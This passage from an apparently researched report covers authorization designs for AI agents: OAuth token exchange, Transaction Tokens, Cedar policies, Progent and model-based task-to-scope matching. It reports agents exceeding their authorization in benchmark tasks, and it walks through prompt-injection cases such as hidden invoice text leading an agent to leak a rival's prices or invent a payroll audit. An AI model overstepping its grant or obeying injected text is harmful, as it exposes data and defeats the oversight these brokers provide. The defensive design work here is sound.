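The outermost name belongs to the agent that is acting now. RFC 8693 forbids the service to base its decision on the names further in, which are only a history. The database therefore can't refuse the call on the basis of the invoice agent's limits, so the broker has to apply them before it issues the token, though the RFC doesn't require it to. South lists chains of agents among the open problems because they lack a clear way to reduce scope at each step.

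### Transaction Tokens

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) adds some of the missing rules for programs inside one company. When a task starts, a token service issues a signed token that lasts minutes at most. The token contains the user's identity, a unique transaction number, a scope and the details of the task. Every program involved passes the token on unchanged.

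In their example, a customer orders 100 Microsoft shares. The signed token contains the number of shares and the name of the stock, so a compromised program partway along the chain can't change the order to 10,000 shares without invalidating the signature. The invoice agent's token could contain the month and the order number in the same way.

The token service must not issue a token with more scope than the one it received in exchange, and it must refuse the request if it can't determine that token's scope. It may replace a Transaction Token with a narrower one, but not a wider one. A chain of agents needs such replacements because otherwise the scanning agent would receive the same token as the invoice agent. But Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that replacing tokens may defeat their main purpose, which is to keep the details the same from start to finish.

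*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) nevertheless proposes replacing the token at every step from one agent to the next. Each new token updates a separate claim about the agents but keeps the "sub" and "act" values from the start of the transaction. In RFC 8693, "act" names the current agent, so a service that followed that standard could mistake the first agent for the current one.

A thief can reuse a stolen Transaction Token until it expires, unless each program remembers the transaction numbers it has already accepted, which is difficult when many copies of a program run without shared memory. The Transaction Tokens draft also lets a program start a transaction with an unsigned statement about which user it is acting for. If the token service accepts such a statement from the invoice agent, the clerk's name in the resulting token proves only that the agent supplied it. A company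 that wants evidence of the clerk's authority should require a login token.

### When the service belongs to another company

Transaction Tokens are valid only inside one trust domain, a group of systems under the same security policies. Suppose the invoice agent also has to check delivery records at a freight company. With ordinary OAuth, the freight company would ask the clerk for consent on a web page, and the clerk's employer would have no record of the connection.

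*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) uses the identity provider to make the connection instead. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a signed token in the format shown above.) After the clerk logs in as usual, the agent's program sends the clerk's login token to the identity provider, which applies the employer's policy and returns a signed grant addressed to the freight company. The program presents this grant to the freight company's token issuer, which decides how much access to allow and issues a token for the delivery records.

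This gives the employer a say in which connections its agents make, and spares the clerk a consent page for each one. But both companies have to trust the same identity provider for logins. The freight company can trust several providers, but it has to set up each one and match that provider's users to local accounts. This setup work is realistic for a large software vendor with corporate customers, but much less so for a small supplier that the agent contacts once.

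The freight company may also never learn which agent is calling. The grant has to name the clerk and the registered application, but naming the agent is optional. Parecki and colleagues also give no rules for checking an actor token. If ten agents run inside one registered application, their grants could look the same. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal, would have every token name the application, the user and the acting agent separately, because current specifications do this inconsistently.

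The underlying method, which repeats the same exchange at every boundary between trust domains, is the closest of these to becoming a standard. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes it, and in August 2026 was in the queue for publication as a Proposed Standard. The working group had also reached consensus on version 11 of Transaction Tokens and planned to submit it for approval in December. The Identity Assertion grant was less advanced. Its May version was still a working-group document, although Parecki (2026) told the group's mailing list that several developers were already building parts of it.

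Even when all three are finished, cancelling access will be difficult, because a token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the clerk stops the task, the broker can refuse further requests, but the freight company's token keeps working until it expires or someone tells the freight company to revoke it.

South concludes that existing OAuth standards work well when an agent stays inside one trust domain and works while its user is present. They may fall short when an agent crosses company boundaries, works unattended for a long time, or uses several people's permissions at once. The invoice agent's morning run mostly meets the conditions under which the standards work well, but its freight enquiry does not.

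### OIDC-A and Binding Agent ID

Two proposals from late 2025 would give the broker more evidence about who is behind a request. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) extends the OpenID Foundation's login standard with claims about agents, including a full record of the delegation chain. Each entry lists the party granting authority, the agent receiving it, the time, the scope and the issuer that confirmed the step.

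Whoever checks the record must confirm that the times are in order, that every issuer is trustworthy, and that the agent receiving authority at one step is the one passing it on at the next. They must also check that no step grants more authority than the previous party had. This is the shrinking rule that RFC 8693 lacks, and it means the earlier agents in the chain affect the decision. But signatures on the individual steps are optional, and without them the broker has to trust that the latest token's issuer copied the history correctly.

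Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focus more on liability in *Binding Agent ID*. They argue that an AI system has no legal standing, so every action must be traceable to a person or organization. In their design, the agent checks its operator's biometric data against a stored template, and a blockchain records which user owns which agent. The agent then proves cryptographically that it is running the registered program, without revealing the private data behind the proof. A separate signed statement contains the user's permissions.

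OIDC-A is the better fit for the invoice agent because the company already has a login service and mainly needs to track authority from one agent to the next. But it is one person's proposal, and Nagabhushanaradhya reports no tests. Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that checking a proof takes milliseconds. Their design makes more sense for strangers whose agents trade with each other and who might later dispute who placed an order. It is awkward for a finance team because it ties each agent to one owner, and there is nobody to scan when an agent runs overnight.

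Lin and colleagues also say that verifying the operator protects against command injection. It does when an unauthorized person types the command, but not when the command is inside a supplier's invoice, because the right clerk is still operating the right program.

### The confused deputy

The name for this problem comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, at a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

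One user gave the compiler the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence to write in the directory, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

The intersection rule would have protected the billing file, because the user had no right to it. But it would also have stopped the compiler from saving its statistics, since the user had no right to that file either. An agent with duties of its own, such as writing a run log, has the same problem. The broker should give it one token for the clerk's work and another for its own, and never combine them.

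Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they had one themselves.

This is much harder to apply to a language model. Suppose suppliers can see the notes on their own orders through an online portal. One supplier hides an instruction in its October invoice for the agent to look up a rival's October invoices and copy the prices into the matching note. The clerk has asked for ordinary matching that day, so the task grant covers reading October's invoices and writing notes.

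The agent requests one token to read the rival's invoices and another to write the note. Its certificate and the clerk's login token are both genuine. The clerk's permissions, the agent's registration and the task grant all allow both actions. The broker therefore issues the same tokens as on any other morning, and the supplier reads its rival's prices in the portal.

The supplier never presented a credential, so the tokens don't name it. They record who granted the authority but not whose words led the agent to use it. Hardy's operating system could at least have looked up the permissions of the user who provided the file name. But the model can't reliably separate the clerk's instructions from the supplier's, so the program around it has no reliable way to determine whose permissions should apply to the resulting call.

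A token that covered only the supplier's own invoice would have kept the rival's prices out of reach. To issue one, the broker would have to know which order the agent was working on.

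## How can fixed rules test whether a request fits the agent's job?

A business-logic check compares a credential request with the company's records to test whether the request fits the agent's authorized function and current task. These records can come from a workflow system, software that tracks who is doing which job and how far along it is. If the clerk uses one to send the invoice agent its list of orders, the company has a record of the order the agent is working on.

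An administrator writes fixed rules in advance, and ordinary code applies them. Text hidden in an invoice can change what the agent requests, but not how the code evaluates the request.

### Eight tests for one request

The broker could run these eight tests and approve a request only if it passes all of them:

| Test | Where the facts come from | What the invoice agent's request must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
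| Registered function | Agent registry | The agent's job is matching invoices |
| Action | Request and agent registry | Read invoices or write matching notes |
| Resource | Request and task record | The month of the current task |
| Amount of data | Request and task record | At most one invoice for each order |
| Time | The broker's clock | Between 7:00 and 19:00 |
| State of the task | Workflow system | The task is open |
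| Approvals | Workflow system | The finance manager has approved any access to earlier months |
| Separation of duties | Workflow and payment systems | Whoever matched an invoice does not approve its payment |

The request shows only what the agent is asking for, so the broker has to compare it with facts from systems the agent can't write to. If the agent described its own task, the hidden instruction in the PDF could make it write "payroll audit, approved by the finance director", and a request for payroll data would then fit the task.

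The agent should therefore send only a task number, which the broker looks up in the workflow system. The broker must also confirm that the task belongs to this agent and to the clerk named in the login token, or the agent could send someone else's task number.

If the task number had its own field in Hartman's CB4A, the policy decision point could look up the task without reading the agent's justification.

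An agent that can edit tasks in the workflow system could still change the record. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other national cyber agencies co-wrote, recommends cryptographic integrity checks for task definitions. These checks would reveal tampering, but not a false task created by someone with permission to create tasks.

Agent software often lacks fixed rules that test whether a request fits the agent's job. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several agent frameworks, found that they control which tools an agent has but don't authorize each call by default.

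### A policy for the invoice agent

Administrators can write these tests in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, or in Rego, the language of a policy engine called Open Policy Agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper with contributors from Google, Amazon and IBM, suggests either. In Cedar, the invoice agent's policy could look like this:

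```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource is InvoiceMonth
)
when {
  context.task.agent == principal &&
  context.task.state == "open" &&
  (resource == context.task.month ||
   context.task.approvedMonths.contains(resource)) &&
  context.maxInvoices <= context.task.orderCount &&
  context.hour >= 7 && context.hour < 19
};

permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
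  action == Action::"writeNote",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.task.agent == principal &&
  context.task.state == "open" &&
  context.task.kind == "matching" &&
  context.task.orders.contains(resource) &&
  context.hour >= 7 && context.hour < 19
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"approvePayment",
  resource is Invoice
)
when { resource.matchedBy == principal };
```

The "principal" is whoever makes the request. The "context" contains the task record, the time and the requested number of invoices. The two "permit" rules let the agent read invoices and write notes. The "forbid" rule stops anyone who matched an invoice from approving its payment. The broker also limits the result to what the clerk may do.

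Cedar refuses any request that no "permit" rule covers, and a "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. The "forbid" rule on approving payments has no effect on the invoice agent today, because no "permit" rule lets the agent approve them. If an administrator later lets every finance agent approve small payments, the "forbid" rule will still stop the invoice agent from doing so.

Cedar skips any rule that refers to a missing fact. This is safe for a "permit" rule but not for a "forbid" rule. For example, if an invoice's record has no "matchedBy" entry, Cedar skips the ban on approving its payment. Administrators can find most of these gaps before anyone uses a policy by having Cedar check it against a schema, which lists the expected facts and their types.

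Suppose that at nine in the morning on 7 October the agent has 40 orders to match and makes three requests:

- **October's invoices, up to 40 of them.** The task is open and belongs to this agent, and the month, amount and time all pass. The broker approves the request.
- **Payroll records.** No "permit" rule covers them, so Cedar refuses. The administrator didn't have to think of payroll when writing the policy, and the reason for the request makes no difference.
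- **Every invoice since 2019.** This covers 94 months, and only October 2026 passes. Cedar can only allow or deny a request, so the broker has to split this one into 94 monthly requests. It then issues a token for up to 40 of October's invoices. With Open Policy Agent, the policy could return the permitted month directly.

This policy would not stop the supplier who wants a rival's prices, because the rival's invoices are also from October. To prevent that, the company could have the workflow system release one order at a time, and limit each token to invoices for that order.

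But if the agent had matched the rival's order ten minutes earlier, the prices might still be in the text it sends to the model, and the agent could copy them into the note without a new read token. To prevent this, the company would also need to start each order in a fresh session, with nothing carried over.

### Why each field needs a type

The broker and the database have to interpret a request the same way. Suppose the agent enters -1 as the maximum number of invoices. The policy above checks only that the number is no more than 40, so -1 passes. Some programs treat -1 as "no limit", and a database that did so would return every invoice for the month.

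Typed parsing converts each field into a value of a defined type and rejects the request if any field doesn't fit. For example, a maximum must be a positive whole number, a month must be a real calendar month, and an action must be on a fixed list.

A rule that compares only part of a request's text can accept requests outside the agent's job. If the job covers only October 2026, a rule that accepts any month starting with "2026-1" would also accept November and December. The path "invoices/2026-10/../../payroll" starts in the right folder but leads to payroll.

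Two programs can also interpret the same malformed request differently. If a request contains the action field twice, first as "read" and then as "delete", the broker might check the first while the database carries out the second. The broker should therefore build the token from the values it parsed instead of copying the agent's text. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) require a canonical encoding, which gives each request exactly one written form, because without one it can be unclear what the system authorized.

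A free-text database query is much harder to check, because an agent can word a request for the same payroll table in many ways. For an agent with a narrow job, the company should offer fixed operations instead, such as "get invoice by order number".

### Finer limits than a scope

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short name such as "invoices.2026-10.read". To limit a token to one order and one invoice, the company would need a new scope name for every order. Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9396, lets a program describe the access it wants as structured data instead:

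```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "invoice_read",
  "locations": ["https://invoices.example.com"],
  "actions": ["read"],
  "month": "2026-10",
  "order": "PO-4471",
  "max_invoices": 1
}]
```

RFC 9396 makes only the "type" field mandatory. The company decides which other fields an "invoice_read" request may contain, and the RFC requires the token issuer to refuse any request with an unknown type or invalid fields.

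A request can include several of these objects, each with its own service and actions, so one request can cover both invoices and notes without the extra access a combined scope would give. As in a token exchange, the broker's response lists the access it actually granted.

If the invoice database ignores a limit such as "max_invoices", the company needs a proxy to enforce it.

### Using a separate decision service

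The company may want one service to make access decisions for its broker, databases and websites. AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, defines a common format for querying such a service. The broker could send this:

```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "invoice-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "read" },
  "resource": { "type": "invoice_month", "id": "2026-10" },
  "context":  { "task": "T-2210", "max_invoices": 40 }
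}
```

The service looks up the task, applies its policy and returns true or false. The broker can also send many queries at once, which would suit the request for 94 months of invoices. Because the format doesn't depend on the policy language, the company could move from Cedar to Open Policy Agent without rewriting the broker.

The format doesn't define everything inside it, so the broker and the service still have to agree on what "max_invoices" means. The broker also has to confirm that the answer comes from the real service, and refuse the request if the service is unavailable. The Coalition for Secure AI requires this refusal at gateways that control highly capable agents.

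### Checking every request again

The six-agency guidance announced by CISA (2026) warns against checking an agent's permissions only when the agent starts, because an attacker can then exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

In one hypothetical case, an attacker compromises a customer-support agent's scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on stored decisions. The attacker uses the agent to manage customers' accounts, then reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds. To prevent this, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central policy decision point that checks every request.

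The action matters as well as the job. In another case, an agent that installs security patches can write anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious insider tells it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. A rule that let the agent write only to the software it was patching would have blocked the deletion.

The guidance also recommends separate roles for agents that read data and agents that act on it. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. But the agencies offer no sample rules or test results. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which might rule out an invoice agent that can see suppliers' bank details.

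The Coalition for Secure AI gives a sample rule for an invoice agent that can also make payments. The rule allows a payment if the agent is acting for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, and a risk score is below 70.

The rule is a sensible start, but it doesn't link the payment to an invoice. An agent under an attacker's control could pay 4,900 to an approved supplier that was owed nothing, then do it again a minute later, unless the risk score caught it. Checking each payment against the task record would stop those with no matching invoice.

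The same paper describes "intent claims", which record the agent's intended action, such as "process_invoice". If the agent supplies these claims, they have the same weakness as a task record it writes.

### Proving that a request satisfies a policy

A broker may need to check a request against information that the agent's owner wants to keep private. For example, a freight company might release delivery records only to customers whose credit limit is above a certain amount, but a customer might not want to disclose its exact limit. In a September 2026 journal paper, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández describe a prototype they built for such cases. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it.

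The agent proves that it knows the secret behind its public identifier, that its plan matches a published hash, and that the plan and its private attributes satisfy the policy. The broker checks this proof and refuses any nonce it has already accepted. An attacker can't reuse the proof for another agent or a different plan.

On a desktop computer, the agent took about 0.4 seconds to prepare a proof, and the broker took about 0.3 seconds to check it. These times include starting the program, so a service that was already running would probably be faster. The proof was only 805 bytes.

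A valid proof can still be based on a wrong policy. If an administrator forgot to include the month in the policy, the agent could correctly prove that it may read every invoice since 2019. The three conditions also don't require anyone to vouch for the private attributes, so an agent could apparently claim whatever credit limit the policy requires. A real system would need a bank or other trusted party to sign that figure.

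Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge that the proof doesn't show whether the agent later carries out the approved plan. Their prototype also leaves out the circumstances of the request, such as the state of a task, and no independent expert has audited it. Such a proof would add little in the invoice agent's case, because the agent's own company runs the broker and can check the facts directly.

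### When there is no single smallest permission

Agents often have more access than they need. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add to what an agent can do. It found that 6,590 of them, or almost 10%, had actions that went beyond the user's task. The figure is approximate because the detection method makes some mistakes.

An administrator who wants to grant as little access as possible may still have to choose between different kinds of risk. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) looked for the smallest set of permissions that would be enough for each of thousands of tasks built from Microsoft's and Google's published permission tables.

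In 30% to 33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services, there was no single smallest set of permissions. Two or more sets were sufficient, and none contained another. For Google's services, this happened in about 3% of tasks. These figures describe the permission tables and may differ for the tasks that companies give their agents.

For example, a program can read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, with either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services and allows changes to data. The other covers 565 operations in 27 services but is read-only. A company worried about tampering would choose the read-only permission, while one worried about leaks might choose the narrower one.

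A simple risk rating doesn't always help with this choice. Two Microsoft permissions let a program list and create certain access grants. One reaches 355 parts of Microsoft Graph and the other only 11, but both have Microsoft's highest risk rating, so a rule based on the rating alone would treat them the same.

MiniScope, a 2025 framework by Zhu and colleagues, tries to automate the choice. According to Xu, it assigns weights to permissions and searches for the set with the lowest total weight that will complete the agent's plan. But Zhu and colleagues don't discuss what should happen when several sets tie. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access, which seems right, because the severity of each risk depends on the company.

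### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

The invoice agent is an easy case because its job barely changes. Much of the work companies want to give agents is less predictable. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. Nobody can write a rule for what the agent will need until it has read the email.

Task templates can cover much of this work. The finance department might have separate templates for matching orders, finding missing invoices, and handling disputed bills. The clerk picks one and fills in the month and orders, and the broker applies that template's rules. If no template fits, the broker can use a narrow default, such as read-only access to documents the clerk has attached.

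A system could instead work out the permissions from the user's words. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that these words can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for more than the user intended. Templates avoid much of this risk because a person chooses from a fixed list.

*CapScope*, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), limits the agent's authority for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool results. Instructions hidden in those files can't raise the limit, and any agents that help with the task receive part of the same authority. However, a limit based on a bad prediction of what the task needs may block useful work or let an attacker do too much.

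An agent can also request access one step at a time. In *Progent*, a language model writes an initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary code checks each call against the current policy and blocks anything the policy doesn't allow.

A solver, a program that checks logical statements, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy would allow any call that the current one doesn't, it needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

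In the to-do example, the initial policy lets the agent search only for the named email. The list includes instructions to summarize recent messages and post the summary in Slack, so the agent needs approval for those tools. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow messages only to that user. If a malicious email then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model may propose permission to send email, but the solver will flag this as an expansion of the policy.

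Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with hidden malicious instructions. The system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

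These results are weaker evidence about the solver than they seem. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing. Most of the protection came from the policies the model wrote. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

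Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. That low rate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many interruptions a busy user would face in a day or how long each decision would take.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes *Progent* because people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and because malicious text could lead the system to loosen its own rules. The approval step in *Progent*'s May 2026 version prevents the system from loosening its rules silently, but Shi and colleagues admit that this doesn't help if the user approves the wrong change.

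An agent that requests access in steps seems to gain few extra permissions. Xu tested this on 23,448 sequences of operations in Google's services. In about 99% of them, an agent that requested the minimum at each step ended up with no more access than one given the whole sequence in advance.

But the earlier permissions also have to expire. *CreepScope* (2026) points out that authorizing each request correctly is different from keeping access to a minimum throughout a credential's life. If the invoice agent's tokens lasted all day instead of 60 seconds, the agent could still use the first order's token while working on the fortieth.

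These approaches are hard to compare because researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, since a broker could stop every attack by refusing every request.

Some tasks will remain difficult to cover with any fixed rule. If the clerk asks an agent to find out why October's costs rose, the broker can restrict it to reading financial records and require approval for anything else. But if the agent then asks for the salary of someone who joined that month, a fixed rule can't determine whether the clerk meant the task to include it.

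## Should a language model judge whether a request fits the task?

A language model could try to judge whether a request fits the task, because it can read what the clerk asked for and compare it with the access the agent wants. In October 2025, two groups of researchers at Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment, proposed having a model do this inside the broker. Hartman's CB4A bars part of the idea, and NIST's October 2026 guidance points against most of it.

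### What a model can add to fixed rules

Suppose the clerk tells a general finance assistant to "prepare the quarterly review", and the assistant requests read access to the ledger. The clerk never mentioned the ledger, so a fixed rule has nothing to match. An administrator could write a template for quarterly reviews, but it could miss a request for "a Q3 summary for the board". A model would probably recognize both as the same kind of work and infer that it usually requires figures from the ledger but not permission to change them.

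*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes this as a gap between the user's goal and what a system can enforce. A scope such as "files.read" doesn't record why the agent needs the files, which ones are relevant, or who may receive them. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". The permitted amount depends on a balance the agent hasn't looked up yet, so no scope written in advance can express it.

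Agents also exceed their tasks often enough to justify some kind of check. In the benchmark *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents did something unauthorized in 19.2% of tasks. Completing a task did not mean that an agent had stayed within its authorization. GLM 5.3, for example, completed almost every task but exceeded its authorization in up to 24.8% of tasks. Some of the tasks include malicious instructions or other pressure to overstep, so the rate in ordinary office work may be lower.

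*LLMAC* (2026) goes furthest, proposing a language model as the single decision layer for all access control. The model would evaluate roles, circumstances and workflow state together, then produce a plain-language explanation of its decision. The explanation would help an auditor only if it reflected how the model reached that decision, which is not guaranteed.

### How a broker can match a task to a scope

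El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, built and tested the more careful of the two Cisco proposals. It relies on a trusted proxy, a program between the user and the agent that the broker has reason to believe. With the finance assistant, it would work like this:

1. The clerk types "prepare the quarterly review". The proxy stores the sentence and passes it to the assistant with a request number.
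2. The assistant decides what it needs and asks for scopes through the proxy, quoting the request number.
3. The proxy finds the clerk's original sentence, attaches it to the request along with the assistant's identity, and forwards everything to the broker.
4. The broker compares the sentence with each requested scope and issues a token for the ones that match.

The assistant never supplies the description of its own task, so it can't improve that description to get more access.

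El Helou and colleagues tried two ways of making the comparison. In the first, a model reads the task and describes the ideal tool for it. The broker converts this description and those of all the available tools into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It approves the request if the requested tool is the closest match and passes a similarity threshold. This method works only for tasks that need one tool.

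In the second, simpler method, the broker gives a model the task and the requested tool's name and description, and asks whether the tool is suitable. If a task needs several tools, the broker asks about each one separately. Both methods used OpenAI's GPT-4o, set to vary its answers as little as possible.

### How often the matcher was wrong

To test the methods, El Helou and colleagues created a dataset called ASTRA. They collected the tools from 12 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. The smallest server had 10 tools and the largest, GitHub's, had 90. They picked groups of one, two or three tools from the same server and told GPT-4o to write three realistic tasks for each group without naming the tools. This produced 1,056 tasks for each group size, which they split into validation and test sets with no tools in common.

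They then simulated good and bad requests. Each good request was for a tool from the task's own set. Of the bad requests, 80% were for another tool chosen at random from the same server, and the rest were for a tool from a different server. For comparison, they also prepared 1,056 tasks of each size from Toucan, a public dataset.

The table shows both wrong refusals and wrong approvals. The refusal rates follow directly from the published recall, the share of needed tools that the matcher approved. The wrong approvals are calculated from recall and precision, assuming that good and bad requests were equally common, an assumption that fits the published accuracy.

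| Method | Dataset | Tools per task | Needed requests refused | Unneeded requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing embeddings | ASTRA | 1 | 45% | under 1% |
| Comparing embeddings | Toucan | 1 | 22% | about 7% |
| Asking GPT-4o | ASTRA | 1 | 1% | about 7% |
| Asking GPT-4o | ASTRA | 2 | 18% | about 10% |
| Asking GPT-4o | ASTRA | 3 | 43% | about 13% |
| Asking GPT-4o | Toucan | 1 | 0% | about 19% |
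| Asking GPT-4o | Toucan | 2 | 12% | about 23% |
| Asking GPT-4o | Toucan | 3 | 14% | about 22% |

On ASTRA, GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell from 96% with one tool to 86% with two and 72% with three. Most of the decline came from GPT-4o refusing tools that the task needed. El Helou and colleagues think Toucan's three-tool tasks were easier in this respect because many of them read like a list of actions, with one tool for each.

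They conclude that asking GPT-4o is the better method, and it is clearly better for getting work done. But they also write that their main aim is to avoid granting unnecessary access, and the embedding method did that better on both datasets. They describe GPT-4o's performance on the two datasets as generally similar, although it wrongly approved roughly twice as many requests on Toucan as on the other dataset.

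The errors add up when a task requires several tools. With three tools, the false-negative rate reached 78%, so the agent would have received everything it needed only about 22% of the time. Independent mistakes would produce a similar figure, about 19% (0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57). A quarterly review that draws on the ledger, the sales system and last quarter's slides would usually fail.

Wrong approvals add up too if an agent keeps asking. At the 7% rate, an agent that requested all 90 GitHub tools for a one-tool task would get six or seven it didn't need.

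These figures could understate or overstate how well GPT-4o judges requests. A tool counted as wrong if it wasn't in the set the task was based on, even if it could reasonably have done the job, so some of the "wrong" approvals may have been sensible. But GPT-4o both wrote the ASTRA tasks and judged them, and a model's own writing may be easier for it to interpret. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might do much better.

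The biggest weakness of the study by El Helou and colleagues is that they chose the bad requests at random, whereas an agent under an attacker's control would ask for something plausible. They leave it to future work to test requests that imitate an adversarial agent.

### A judge that writes its own policy

The other Cisco paper, *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025), gives the model much more power. It starts from task-based access control (TBAC), in which an agent gets the permissions for one task and loses them when the task ends. A traditional system looks up each task in a database of known tasks. Fleming and colleagues replace that database with a model that writes a policy for whatever the agent proposes.

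The agent submits its goal to the broker. The model receives the goal, a list of security principles, and a list of tools in which each tool has a risk score. It then produces three things: a policy, a risk score for the whole task, and an estimate of its own uncertainty from 0 to 1. The broker applies a simple rule:

escalate if R > θ_risk or v > θ_uncertainty; otherwise approve

R is the task's risk score, v is the model's uncertainty, and each θ is a threshold the company sets. Fleming and colleagues suggest setting R to the highest risk score of any tool in the policy, so that one dangerous tool makes the whole task high-risk.

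The paper illustrates this with two invented cases, using thresholds of 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. In the first, a security agent wants to isolate a compromised database and restore a replacement from a backup. Changing the firewall scores 9.5 for risk and 0.75 for uncertainty, so the request goes to a human analyst. In the second, an agent wants to count the day's sales leads and post the total in Slack. This scores 3.0 for risk and 0.10 for uncertainty, so the broker approves the request automatically.

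Fleming and colleagues report no experiment, so there are no error rates to compare with those of El Helou and colleagues. Their proposal also relies heavily on the uncertainty score, which nobody has shown to be reliable. They suggest estimating it by running the model several times, or by running several models, and measuring how much the proposed policies differ. That could reveal confusion but would be less likely to reveal deception, because a convincing lie might persuade every model on every run.

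The risk score would be a stronger safeguard if ordinary code calculated it. Fleming and colleagues have the language model take the highest number from a list, which doesn't require a language model. Injected text could therefore also make the model report a low risk for a dangerous policy. The researchers recognize this danger and list defences against it as future work.

### Later attempts

*CAPMAS* (2026) builds on the ASTRA dataset and uses a small text encoder instead of a large model. The encoder is trained to predict from the user's request which privileges the task will need, and the agent starts with only those. On tasks from ASTRA and a second dataset, the best encoder predicted exactly the right set about 91% of the time on average, in 17 milliseconds.

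This result is much more encouraging than GPT-4o's 22% on three-tool tasks, although the tests differ, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Every available privilege was known when the encoder was trained, and only the users' requests were new. That is realistic for one company's systems, and retraining after a change took around 100 minutes on a single graphics card. But the errors in the remaining 9% could include unneeded privileges as well as missing ones.

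*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that *CAPMAS* combines this prediction with Macaroons, which are tokens whose holders can add restrictions but can't remove any. The prediction is uncertain, but the services still enforce whatever limits the token contains.

Another approach trains the agent that hands out the work. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent had to decide whether satellite images and legal documents justified a reported boundary change. It gave the images to one helper, the survey measurements to a second and the legal definition to a third. After training, it gave each helper narrower access to tools and files, and the team still completed the task. This single case study shows that narrower delegation is possible, but not how often it works.

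*Beyond OAuth* has a model turn the user's task into exact rules, which a separate verifier enforces on each call. In tests, the verifier blocked all 634 hostile calls. It also authorized all 100 legitimate tasks in a refined wording, but only 71 of them gave an identical result in their original wording. Working out what people mean seems to be harder than enforcing the rules once they exist.

People also disagree about how much access is appropriate. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared models with people deciding whether to grant permissions to mobile apps. Even with information about a person's preferences, the models matched that person's decision 70.42% of the time. After allowing for people's comments on the disagreements, the researchers put the success rate between 79% and 99%, depending on the task. In rare cases, a model made a less safe choice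 than the user. The researchers recommend leaving uncertain decisions to the user. They didn't test company systems, where the right answer depends more on company policy than on personal preference.

### Who wrote the text that the judge reads?

The two Cisco designs differ most in where the task description comes from. In Fleming and colleagues' design, the agent writes it, so the hidden instruction in the PDF could again lead the invoice agent to invent a payroll audit. The model would then write a policy, perhaps a very good one, for an audit that doesn't exist. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious agent could word its task description to obtain excessive permissions.

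El Helou and colleagues' proxy would instead send the judge the clerk's instruction to match October's invoices to the open orders. The supplier's hidden sentence reaches the agent but not the judge, so a request for payroll data would still look out of place. This is probably the best reason to take model-based matching seriously.

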